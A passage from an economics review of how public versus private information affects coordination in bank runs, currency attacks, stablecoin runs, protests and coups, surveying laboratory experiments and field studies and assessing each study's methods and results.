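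When everyone knows Y, there are two equilibria at any value of Y between T and 76. The group earns most if it attacks whenever Y is above T. With T = 20, the global-games solution for very precise private signals predicts a higher cutoff of 44. At Y = 44, an attack needs nine people to succeed, so a participant who attacks needs at least eight of the other 14 to join. If the participant thinks every number from 0 to 14 is equally likely, the chance of this is 7 in 15, and the expected payoff from attacking is 7/15 of 44, which is just over T.

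The table gives the average cutoffs of students new to the game, estimated from the last four rounds with each T.

| | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Measured, everyone sees Y | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Measured, private signals | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Prediction for the private signals used | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Prediction for very precise private signals | 44 | 64 |

The results supported much of the theory. About 92 per cent of strategies fitted a sensible cutoff, with no significant difference between the two conditions. Cutoffs rose when the safe option paid more and when an attack needed more people, as the global-games solution predicts. The exact predictions were less accurate. For private signals, the predicted cutoff was very close to the observed one at T = 20 but nine points too high at T = 50.

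Common information moved cutoffs slightly towards the outcome that was best for the group. In a later regression, Heinemann estimates the difference between the conditions at 3.6 points. In the working paper, the value of Y above which attacks succeeded differed by 2.45, which makes a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely when Y is drawn at random.

The results contradict the idea that several equilibria make crises unpredictable. With common information, groups settled on a cutoff within a few rounds and kept to it. A single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones in 24 of 26 cases with common information, and in about a third of cases with private information. The working paper concludes that attacks were slightly more predictable with common information, while the published article concludes that they were about equally predictable in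 both conditions.

This doesn't show that there was only one equilibrium. At T = 20, groups with common information settled on cutoffs ranging from about 33 to 48, and any of these is an equilibrium if the whole group uses it. But cutoffs in groups with private signals varied almost as much, from about 38 to 50. Cutoffs at T = 20 were also about five points lower in groups that had already played with T = 50 than in groups that started with T = 20.

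The results also conflict with Heinemann and Illing's prediction that more precise private information makes attacks less likely. If common information is the limiting case of very precise private signals, it should have reduced attacks, but it increased them.

On this evidence, public information helped people coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action, B. Whether that harms an institution depends on which action requires coordination. Speculators have to act together to break a currency peg, so public information puts the peg at greater risk. When lenders have to act together to keep a firm alive, B means renewing the loan. Heinemann and colleagues therefore expect public information to make wasteful liquidations rarer, and they recommend that firms give all their lenders the same precise information.

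Two other experiments found even smaller differences. In one, published in 2007, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter used a two-player game with only five possible states. Behaviour did not differ significantly between common and private information, and in both conditions players converged on the equilibrium of the private-information game. In that equilibrium everyone played safe, so caution alone could explain the result. Heinemann and colleagues suspect that five states were too few to reveal a subtle effect.

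The other experiment was a stag hunt, in which a risky choice pays off only if others make it too. Groups of eight played for 100 rounds, and the value of the safe option changed every round. On the experiment's scale, the global-games solution was to take the risk when the safe option was worth less than 300, but the group would do best if everyone took it at any value below 500. Players' cutoffs approached 500 whether they saw the exact value or a private signal of it. One group with common information reached it almost perfectly. But earlier stag hunts with changing payoffs had also produced unusually good coordination, so the design may explain much of this result.

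### People who see both signals

Announcements about real institutions contain errors, and people also have private information. Cornand's *Speculative Attack and Informational Structure* (2004; revised version published in 2006) adapted the currency experiment to include both. In six sessions, each of the 15 participants saw one private and one public signal, both within 10 points of Y. In another six, everyone saw two public signals of the same quality.

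Participants who received one public and one private signal relied more on the public one in nine of twelve cases. Cornand reports the probability of this happening by chance as both 1.9 and 7.3 per cent. The correct figure is 7.3 per cent, because 1.9 per cent is the probability of ten or more cases out of twelve. The twelve cases also come from only six groups, so the evidence is only suggestive.

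Replacing one public signal with a private one made attacks rarer. The average value of Y above which attacks succeeded rose from 36.4 to 41.3 at T = 20, and from 54.9 to 56.4 at T = 50. Outcomes also became easier to predict, as the range of Y in which some attacks failed and others succeeded shrank from 6.3 to 3.5 points at T = 20, and from 15.2 to 7.7 at T = 50. Cornand suggests that people have an obvious point to coordinate on when there is a single public signal, but are unsure which to follow when there are two, and concludes that a central bank should publish one clear signal. But the difference in predictability is only marginally significant, and at T = 50 most of it comes from three inexperienced groups.

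In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) measured how much weight people give to private and public signals. In their experiment, 288 participants played a two-player version of the beauty contest, with a new random partner each round. Each participant saw a private and a public signal of θ, both within 10 points of the true value, and chose a number. They lost points for choosing a number far from θ or from their partner's number.

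In the table, a level-1 player ignores the partner and chooses their best estimate of θ, which gives each signal a weight of one half. A level-2 player plays the best reply to a level-1 partner, and higher levels come closer to the equilibrium. The measured weights come from the later rounds when the experimenters split the data. Where the table gives a range, its two ends are the averages for two sets of sessions.

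| Weight on matching (r) | Public signal's weight at level 2 | In equilibrium | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 48–49% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 67% | 54–56% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 77–82% |

People lean towards the public signal when they want to match others, but by less than the equilibrium requires. When r was 0.25 or 0.5, repetition did not bring their choices closer to equilibrium. This underweighting of the public signal weakens the welfare case against public information, since in Morris and Shin's model more precise public information never lowers welfare if everyone reasons at level 2.

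A mistake about other people's beliefs explains part of the gap. Some participants guessed their partner's estimate of θ before playing any coordination game. The public signal should get a weight of 75 per cent in this guess, as it did for the two depositors at the start, but they gave it only 57 per cent. Those who guessed after 40 rounds of coordination games gave it 72 per cent. Cornand and Heinemann calculate how people would have played if this had been their only mistake. In 22 of 24 groups, participants relied on their private signals even more than this calculation predicts.

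Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, similarly find that people substantially overuse private information in a game with others, but not when they face the same kind of problem alone.

When earnings depended only on matching (r = 1), groups with only private signals earned an average of 10 points out of a possible 100. The same groups later earned 88 when they also had a public signal. Other groups, which had only a public signal, earned 92.

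### More precise private signals

In the theory, a person with better private information knows more about θ but no more about how their signal compares with other people's. Experimental subjects behave as if they knew more about both. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (Szkup and Trevino, 2020), 202 students played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. For θ between 0 and 100, it succeeded only if both players took it. The players knew that θ was normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and the experimenters varied the noise in the players' private signals.

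| Standard deviation of private noise | Predicted cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 36 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 1 | 35 | 28 |
| 0 (θ known to both) | several equilibria | 22 |

Players took the risk when their signal was above their cutoff, so a lower cutoff means they cooperated more readily. Players with very precise signals set much lower cutoffs than those with noisy ones. The theory predicts the opposite, because players with more precise signals rely less on the encouraging average of 50. When both players knew θ exactly, more than three quarters set their cutoff at 18, the best value for the pair. With a noise of 1, pairs earned an average of 34.5 points per round, compared with 23.6 in the predicted equilibrium.

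To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked other players what they believed about θ and about their partners' choices. On average, these players estimated θ accurately, especially when their signals were fairly precise. But they overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risk when signals were precise, and underestimated it when signals were noisy.

The pessimism may come from the same mistake as in the beauty contest. A player with a noisy signal should expect the partner, who also knows that the average is 50, to give it a lot of weight too. The players apparently took too little account of this shared knowledge.

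Szkup and Trevino suggest that greater transparency could make lenders more confident that others will renew their loans. But the players in the experiment used private signals, so the results support improving private information more directly than they support making public announcements.

### Messages with no information

In theory, people should ignore sunspots when private signals leave a single equilibrium. Heinemann and Moradi (2018) tested this in *Sunspots in Global Games* by selling people a message that contained no useful information.

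The 176 participants played in 22 groups of eight. Investing paid 58 points if enough of the group invested and 8 if not, while staying out paid 33. The number of investors needed was random. Some groups saw this number exactly, while members of other groups got private signals of it with a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 2. For one point, anyone could read a message that recommended one of the two actions. Participants knew that the computer chose the recommendation at random and that everyone who read it saw the same one.

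About 70 per cent of participants bought the message at least once, and buyers followed it 83 per cent of the time. In about a third of the groups, following the message was the most likely choice over some middle range of signals in some rounds. Most groups learned to ignore it, and the share of decisions that followed it fell from about 15 per cent in the first rounds to 7.5 per cent in the last.

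Participants expected about twice as many people to follow the message as actually did. Such beliefs can be enough to make the message matter. If the number of investors needed is close to the number expected, a few people who follow the message could change the outcome. Others then have reason to read it too, which widens the range in which it determines the outcome.

The differences between conditions do not fit the simple theory. Theory allows sunspots to matter when everyone knows the number needed, but in that condition strategies that followed the message over a middle range became less common over time. They became more common when private signals were very noisy.

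Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) used a different coordination game with many equilibria. Irrelevant public signals readily coordinated people's choices if the signals were easy to notice, but less so when people also received irrelevant private signals. Closely correlated private signals could also influence behaviour, even when following them was not an equilibrium. A rumour that reaches most depositors separately might therefore have some of the same effect as a public announcement.

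### Telling depositors about the bank

In *Should regulators always be transparent?* (2021), Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues had participants act as depositors and compared full disclosure of the bank's financial health with no disclosure. Disclosure made runs less likely when the bank was insolvent on average and more likely when it was solvent on average.

This matches the earlier example with a trigger belief of 0.6. The effects came mainly from extreme cases. Disclosure under a weak outlook showed depositors the rare cases when running made no sense, while withholding the news under a strong outlook prevented runs in the rare cases when it was bad.

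The experiment is therefore good evidence that the best policy depends on what depositors already believe. It provides less evidence about the effect of publicity, because it compared telling everyone with telling no one. Isolating the effect of common knowledge would require giving some depositors the same report without letting them know that the others had it.

### How much limited reasoning explains

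Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did not reason beyond about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. Announcing something to a room therefore does not create common knowledge in the theorist's sense. This may be one reason groups in the currency experiment behaved so similarly in the two conditions.

Limited reasoning can also explain why common information did not make behaviour erratic. Suppose T = 20 and a student assumes that each of the others has a 50% chance of attacking. The student's best cutoff is then 48. A student who expects everyone else to use 48 can do no better than use 48 too, so further reasoning doesn't change the cutoff. Students who start from this assumption can therefore settle on 48, even though many other stable cutoffs were possible.

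But the actual cutoff was about 38, so students must have started with more confidence in one another. Heinemann and colleagues find that the students' choices are consistent with each believing that every other student attacks with a probability of about two thirds, which implies cutoffs of 40 at T = 20 and 52 at T = 50. They chose this probability after seeing the data, so it is not a prediction. Heinemann reports that no such probability fits the sessions with private signals.

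In two sessions with private signals and 40 rounds at T = 50, average cutoffs were about 60 and 56, still well below the predicted 66, even though experience should also reduce the need for long chains of reasoning, since people can adjust to what they see others do. Heinemann's explanation is that students earned more by attacking at lower values of Y than in equilibrium, so the group had little reason to move towards it.

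Szkup and Trevino likewise conclude that limited depth of reasoning cannot fully account for their results. It explains well why people put little weight on public signals in the beauty contest. In threshold games, one also has to explain why people are sometimes too confident in others and sometimes not confident enough, which seems to depend partly on how precise their own information is.

### Stakes, crowds and practice

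In the standard currency sessions, choosing A when T was 20 earned a student about five cents. Heinemann also reports two sessions with much higher stakes, in which one decision from each half counted and every point was worth a euro. Cutoffs rose to about 47 at T = 20 and 57 at T = 50 with common information, and to about 56 and 63 with private information. Heinemann attributes the increase to risk aversion.

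The gap between the two conditions also looks larger at T = 20, but the group with common information had played T = 50 first, which normally lowers the later cutoff by about five points. If we allow for this order effect, higher stakes made people more cautious but did not clearly change the effect of common information. Each condition had only one group, and even €50 is small compared with a person's savings.

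Large crowds are harder to reproduce in the laboratory. Belotti (2024) describes work by Arifovic and colleagues that compared bank-run games with 75 to 90 depositors to games with ten, and found relevant differences in behaviour. In a group of 15, one person can visibly affect the outcome, and everyone can see who else is in the room. Real depositors may not know who the others are or what they have heard.

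Laboratory subjects also get a lot of practice. In the first round of the currency experiment, only about 11 of the 15 students used a sensible cutoff, and feedback from earlier rounds raised this to at least 13 by the end. A depositor may face a run once in a lifetime, so the early rounds could be a better guide to a real panic, although most of the analysis concentrates on the later ones.

None of these experiments tests the condition on α/√β directly. Heinemann and colleagues compared private signals with exact common knowledge, the two ends of the range, and Cornand kept the precision of the public signal fixed. A direct test would hold the precision of private signals constant and gradually increase that of a public signal, to see whether groups begin to settle on very different outcomes once the ratio passes about 2.5.

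## Runs, protests and coups observed in the field

Outside the laboratory, an institution or its regulator decides when to disclose information, rather than a researcher assigning it at random. They often disclose because trouble has already begun, so news tends to become public when it is bad. Field studies therefore have to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the news itself, and most do so only partly.

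### A weekend below a dollar

The issuer of a stablecoin promises to redeem each token for a dollar and holds reserves to back the promise. In March 2023, traders knew that Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, kept some of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, but they didn't know how much. As the bank came under strain, USDC slipped below a dollar. Circle then disclosed that it had $3.3 billion there, and the price fell further, to a low of about 87 cents. The price recovered after the US government announced a backstop for the bank.

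Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley (2024), in *Public information and stablecoin runs*, present the episode as a run set off by greater transparency. But the disclosure both made public information about the reserves more precise (a higher α) and made the reserves look worse (a lower z). They attribute the run to the second effect, arguing that transparency lowered the value people expected the reserves to have. Sending each holder the same figure privately would also have lowered that expectation.

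The news about the deposit cannot explain all of the fall. Circle's reserves came to about $40 billion, so even if the whole deposit had been lost, about 92 cents would have remained behind each token, yet the price was 87 cents. Holders may have feared that others would redeem first and leave nothing for the rest. They may also have worried about Circle's other banks, or needed dollars before Monday, when Circle had said normal redemptions would resume.

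Other stablecoins provide a rough comparison. Dai, Frax and Origin Dollar, which all held USDC in reserve, fell along with it, while a group of coins backed by other cryptoassets stayed close to a dollar. Everyone in the market had heard the same news, so publicity did not cause a general flight from stablecoins, and the damage followed exposure to the bank. However, testing the theory would require a coin with the same exposure but without the publicity, and there was none.

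### Four tests on stablecoins

Ahmed and colleagues use a version of the threshold game in which θ is the value of the reserves behind each token and converting a token into dollars has a cost. If the issuer survives, anyone who redeemed has to buy back in and pays the cost again. Suppose keeping a token is worth 1.02 if the issuer survives and nothing if it fails, and each conversion costs 0.01. Redeeming is then worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches about 4 per cent. With very precise private signals, the issuer fails if its reserves are worth less than about 96 cents a token, so an issuer with 92 cents a token would fail. If each conversion cost 0.05, the critical value would drop to about 89 cents and that issuer would survive.

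As in Metz's currency model, more precise public information makes a run on a stablecoin more likely if people expect its reserves to be poor or if conversion is cheap, and less likely otherwise. A version of the model for coins with very volatile reserves adds fat tails, as Morris and Yildiz did, and predicts that a peg will withstand small shocks but not large ones.

In their model, α measures both how much people know about the reserves and how much the reserves vary. A published audit changes only the first. Zhu (2024), in *Stablecoin Runs and Disclosure Policy in the Presence of Large Sales*, accounts for both when calculating the overall probability of a run and gets a slightly different result. Precise public information still helps strong issuers and hurts weak ones, while precise private information does the reverse. Zhu suggests that an opaque coin may be stable partly because its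 holders judge the reserves differently.

To test their predictions, Ahmed and colleagues measure how far a coin's daily closing price is from a dollar, in either direction. For the first three cases, they estimate what would have happened without the event by fitting a regression to the period before it. The regression uses the previous day's deviation, the volatility of Bitcoin and Ether, and conditions in ordinary financial markets. For Dai, they also include the deviations of Tether, the largest stablecoin. They project the regression forward and compare the projection with the actual prices, an approach adapted from the synthetic-control method.

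| Event | Actual average deviation | Projected without the event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's reserves shift towards USDC, September to December 2020 | $0.008 | $0.012 | 33% smaller |
| Dai adds a one-for-one swap with USDC, December 2020 to September 2021 | $0.001 | $0.011 | 91% smaller |
| Doubts about Tether's reserves, October 2018 to June 2019 | $0.009 | $0.001 | 9 times as large |
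| Dai accepts cryptoassets other than Ether, November 2019 to March 2020 | $0.004 | $0.013 | 69% smaller |

The Dai results are weak evidence about the effects of publicity. Anyone can inspect Dai's reserves, so adding USDC changed their quality but not their visibility. The 91 per cent figure also has a simpler explanation. Once people could swap Dai for USDC one for one, the two coins' prices had to stay close, whatever holders believed. And before the change, Dai had mostly traded above a dollar, which is a failure to keep the peg but not a run.

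Ahmed and colleagues expected Dai's reserves to be less volatile once it began to accept cryptoassets other than Ether. But Ether still made up about 98 per cent or more of the reserves, so there was hardly enough diversification to cut deviations by two thirds. The change was technically the launch of a new coin, and other features of the launch may have mattered more.

Tether comes closest to a test of the effect of public doubt. A law firm, not an accounting firm, had reviewed its reserves in June 2018, and by October the press was asking whether every token was backed by a dollar. The price dropped sharply on 15 October. Nothing suggests that the reserves changed that week, so the attention may have caused the drop. The doubts had substance, though, as Tether's own lawyers later stated that dollar assets backed only 74 per cent of the tokens at the end of April 2019.

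The ninefold increase also depends on a projection that Tether's average deviation would fall to $0.001. The actual average fell from $0.011 before the doubts spread to $0.009 afterwards. If calmer markets would have steadied Tether less than projected, the effect was smaller.

The fourth case is TerraUSD, whose issuer held no conventional reserves and relied on a second token of its own, Luna. Between January 2021 and 9 May 2022, TerraUSD strayed further from a dollar when Luna was more volatile, and the effect was stronger when Luna's total value was close to that of the TerraUSD in circulation. Suppose Luna's daily volatility rises from 5 to 15 per cent. If Luna is worth $15 billion more than the outstanding TerraUSD, the predicted deviation rises from $0.00013 to $0.0004. If it is worth only $1 billion more, the deviation rises from $0.0009 to $0.0026. (The paper calls this a 29-fold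 increase, but it is 2.9-fold.)

These estimates leave out the final collapse, when TerraUSD fell to about 12 cents within days. They also cannot show that Luna's volatility caused the deviations, even though the regression uses the previous day's volatility. Luna's value depended on confidence in TerraUSD, so anyone who expected a run on one had reason to sell the other. Angeletos and Werning described this situation, in which a market price both carries information about an institution and depends on whether people desert it. Nobody disclosed anything in this case, so it is evidence about volatile backing rather than transparency.

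### Banks on the list and banks left off it

A better comparison comes from 1932. In February, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new government lender, began making confidential loans to American banks. In August, the Clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly started to publish lists of the borrowers, and the lists were incomplete. *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) finds that depositors withdrew more from the banks on the lists than from borrowers left off.

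Both groups had borrowed in secret during the same crisis, so general conditions cannot explain the difference between them, though they might explain a run on a stablecoin. If chance decided which borrowers were disclosed, disclosure caused the extra withdrawals. But it may have done so without coordinating depositors, because a loan from a rescue fund suggests that a bank is weak, and a depositor who learned of it privately might also have withdrawn.

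An earlier version of the paper, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), reports that the stigma faded for the first banks named once later lists had named others. This fits the simple account less well, because the first banks had still borrowed, which was what had frightened their depositors. Perhaps borrowing looked more ordinary once more banks had done it, or depositors were reassured that a named bank was still open, much as surviving an attack reveals strength in the theory. The most nervous depositors may also have already left.

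The leak also changed which banks borrowed. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, show that afterwards only weaker banks, with smaller reserves of liquid assets, used the exposed facility. Stronger banks went to the Federal Reserve's discount window, which was still confidential. Appearing on a later list was therefore a worse sign about a bank than appearing on the first. Because publicity changed what borrowing meant, it is hard to judge a disclosure policy by holding the news constant and varying only who hears it.

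Anbil concludes that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers' names. The evidence supports secrecy as a way to protect banks that need temporary help. But it does not account for the harm to depositors who would have wanted to leave a bank that was beyond saving, and in the theory, whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on that harm.

A bank can lose deposits because of news that has no bearing on it. ICBA's *Banks that share name with failed institutions experience loss of business* (2024), from a trade association of small American banks, summarises research by Federal Reserve economists. One in five US banks has a name similar to another's. When a bank fails, those with similar names lose about half a per cent of their transaction deposits relative to comparable banks with different names, and the loss doubles if the media cover the failure.

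A bank that shares a failed bank's name is as sound as it was before the failure, so its condition cannot explain the withdrawals. But its customers may think that their own bank has failed. Media coverage could double the effect by reaching more people who make this mistake, even if none of them considers what other depositors will do. A loss of 1 per cent of deposits is also much smaller than a run.

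In a 2022 study of American banks in more ordinary conditions, Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein, Zeqiong Huang and Rahul Vashishtha found that uninsured deposits respond more strongly to a bank's performance when its public reports are more informative. Global games predict this, but so does simple learning, since a depositor who ignored other people's plans would also respond more strongly to a better report. To find a publicity multiplier, researchers would have to know how strongly such a depositor would respond and show that real depositors respond more.

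The most detailed study of the 2023 runs, by Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner, uses records of payments between banks to track money leaving almost as it happened. They identify 22 banks that suffered runs that March, many more than failed. Banks with weak fundamentals were more likely to suffer runs, but many equally weak banks did not. Publicly traded banks were over-represented among those that did.

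Both findings suggest coordination. If fundamentals alone determined the outcome, equally weak banks should have had the same fate, and a falling share price is the kind of public signal that can restore multiple equilibria. But listed banks also differ from unlisted ones in other ways, including the kinds of customers they attract. The runs also differed from the model because large depositors drove them. The model assumes a vast population in which no individual affects the outcome, while a few corporate treasurers can each move a noticeable share of a bank's funds.

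### Published statistics and popular unrest

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018), in *Transparency and (In)stability*, apply similar ideas to protests. Citizens in their model know how they are doing and also see a published figure for the whole economy. The figure contains less noise when the government is more transparent.

In their model, a leader is either good or bad, and the economy does better under a good one. A protest removes the leader if enough people join, and those who join a failed protest are worse off for having joined. Citizens protest if their own income is below a cutoff, which depends on the published figure. If the figure is bad enough, everyone protests, even those who have prospered, because they can all see that the protest will succeed. If it is good enough, nobody does. Accurate figures therefore make it easier to remove bad leaders and harder to remove good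 ones. When protest is already difficult, they also raise the overall risk of removal.

This model is not a global game with a single equilibrium. No citizen would ever protest alone, so there is no dominance region for protesting, and nobody ever protesting is also an equilibrium. Hollyer and colleagues set aside that equilibrium and the one in which everyone always protests, because neither depends on how well the government performs. Their evidence can therefore support the idea that public statistics help people coordinate, but it doesn't test the uniqueness theorem.

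Their transparency index scores 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 on how much data they reported to the World Bank across 240 economic variables, whatever the figures showed. They take economic growth from a separate dataset that outside researchers compile. They can therefore test whether publishing matters at a given level of economic performance, which the stablecoin studies could not do.

Among autocracies, a country one standard deviation higher on the index has a 40 to 50 per cent higher risk of losing its regime to a revolt or a transition to democracy. An annual risk of 2 per cent, for example, would become nearly 3 per cent. The estimate is fairly stable across specifications but imprecise, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.17. A rise of one standard deviation in economic growth lowers the risk by 30 to 50 per cent.

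The theory also predicts that growth matters more where people can see the figures. Moving from very low to very high growth is estimated to reduce the risk about three times as much in transparent autocracies as in opaque ones, but the margin of error is so wide that the difference could be due to chance.

The kinds of unrest involved provide stronger support. More transparent autocracies have more general strikes and anti-government demonstrations, even when Hollyer and colleagues control for press freedom. They do not have more assassinations or guerrilla wars, and they seem to have a lower risk of coups. If transparency were only a sign of a weak government, all of these should be more common. Strangers in a crowd need some way of knowing that others are angry too, which a small group of officers can learn by asking one another.

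In democracies the relationship is reversed, and more transparent governments face less unrest. Hollyer and colleagues attribute this to elections, which let voters remove a bad leader without protesting. Better statistics make elections work better, so people have less need to protest. Elections also show everyone how widespread discontent is, which leaves less for published statistics to reveal.

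These findings do not prove that publishing data causes revolts, as Hollyer and colleagues acknowledge. If governments publish more because they see unrest coming, transparency and unrest will rise together even if openness helps calm the public. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as Hollyer and colleagues do, that such behavior by worried autocrats should make the true effect larger than their estimate. The transparency index also varies much more between countries than over time, so the results for regime collapse depend largely on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

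### Fitting the threshold game to coups

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, estimate the threshold game itself, using data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 had at least one attempted coup, and 376 of those had a successful one.

In the model, each case has two stages. First, a coup attempt takes place if it would benefit the participants. People then play the threshold game, in which withdrawing means joining the coup. Income, growth and political institutions help determine the benefits, the strength of the regime or both.

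To estimate how noisy the private signals are, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each coup. No dataset records that, so they rely on descriptions of the coups. They assume that fewer than 10 per cent of potential participants joined a coup described as a narrow conspiracy, and that more than 90 per cent joined one described as popular.

| Type of coup | Failed | Succeeded |
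|---|---|---|
| Narrow conspiracy | 198 | 0 |
| In between | 254 | 305 |
| Popular | 11 | 71 |

If everyone knew the regime's strength almost exactly, nearly everyone would join a coup that was going to succeed and almost no one would join one that was going to fail. Popular coups that fail, and coups with middling support, are therefore signs that people's private information about the regime's strength is noisy. In the simplest version of the model, the estimated standard deviation of this noise is 1.02.

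The noise in private signals is large on a scale where the regimes whose fate depends on participation lie between 0 and 1. Baker and colleagues fix the standard deviation of what everyone knows beforehand at 1, so the precision of public information, α, is 1. The precision of private signals, β, is about 0.96, so participants give their own signal about half the weight in their estimate. The ratio α/√β is then 1.02, well below the limit of 2.51, so there is a single equilibrium. Private information is poor, and the equilibrium is unique only because public information is poor as well, which is not the reason theorists usually have in mind.

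When other variables enter the model, Baker and colleagues estimate the noise at about 1.75, which is still below the limit. The coefficients they print for their preferred version imply lower noise, rising from about 0.6 in 1950 to 1.4 in 2021. Taken literally, this rise means that potential plotters have become worse informed over seventy years, which would be surprising. The estimate also depends on the cutoffs between types of coup, and is larger if a popular coup needs 95 per cent support and a conspiracy has less than 5 per cent.

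More importantly, these figures can't show that coups have a single equilibrium. Baker and colleagues assume that the noise is below the limit, because otherwise their model would not give a definite probability for each outcome. The estimate of 1.02 is not right at that limit, which is mildly reassuring. Testing the assumption would require also fitting a model with several equilibria and comparing how well the two models explain the data.

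The evidence on how well the model fits is also limited. With no explanatory variables, the model reproduces the overall frequency of coup attempts, about 8 per cent of country-years, and a simplified version without noise reproduces the success rate of about 45 per cent. But that version has two free constants, and two constants can normally match two averages. Baker and colleagues do not report how well the model predicts coups that it was not fitted to, or whether it predicts them better than an ordinary regression.

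In their simulations, which use a sample with 398 coup-years, raising an index of reliable information by one standard deviation leaves the number of attempts unchanged and the number of successes almost unchanged. It mainly reduces the number of popular coups that fail, from three to about one. The number of attempts could not have changed, because in this model an attempt depends only on its benefits, not on whether the plotters expect others to join. The model therefore leaves out the stage at which fear of acting alone probably stops most coups.

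### Publicity without new information

Almost all of these studies, like the laboratory experiment on bank disclosure, compare telling everyone with telling no one. A regulator is unlikely to inform a real bank's depositors privately just to isolate the effect of publicity, but something similar might happen by accident, for instance if a report reached some customers by post well before newspapers covered it.

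The choice to disclose can bias the results in either direction. An issuer like Circle may disclose only when rumours force it to, so disclosures will tend to precede runs even if silence would have made things worse. Sound institutions may publish willingly, which makes transparency look safer than it is. The 1932 lists are useful because the borrowers did not choose whether to be named, but once banks knew that their names might appear, they could avoid the lists by borrowing elsewhere.

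Researchers also rarely observe what people believe about one another. When only one of two banks that look equally weak suffers a run, the two groups of depositors may have settled on different equilibria, or the bank that fell may have been weaker in some way that its accounts did not show. Withdrawals look the same in both cases. Payment records can show within minutes who withdrew, but not whether they feared the bank's losses or withdrawals by other depositors.
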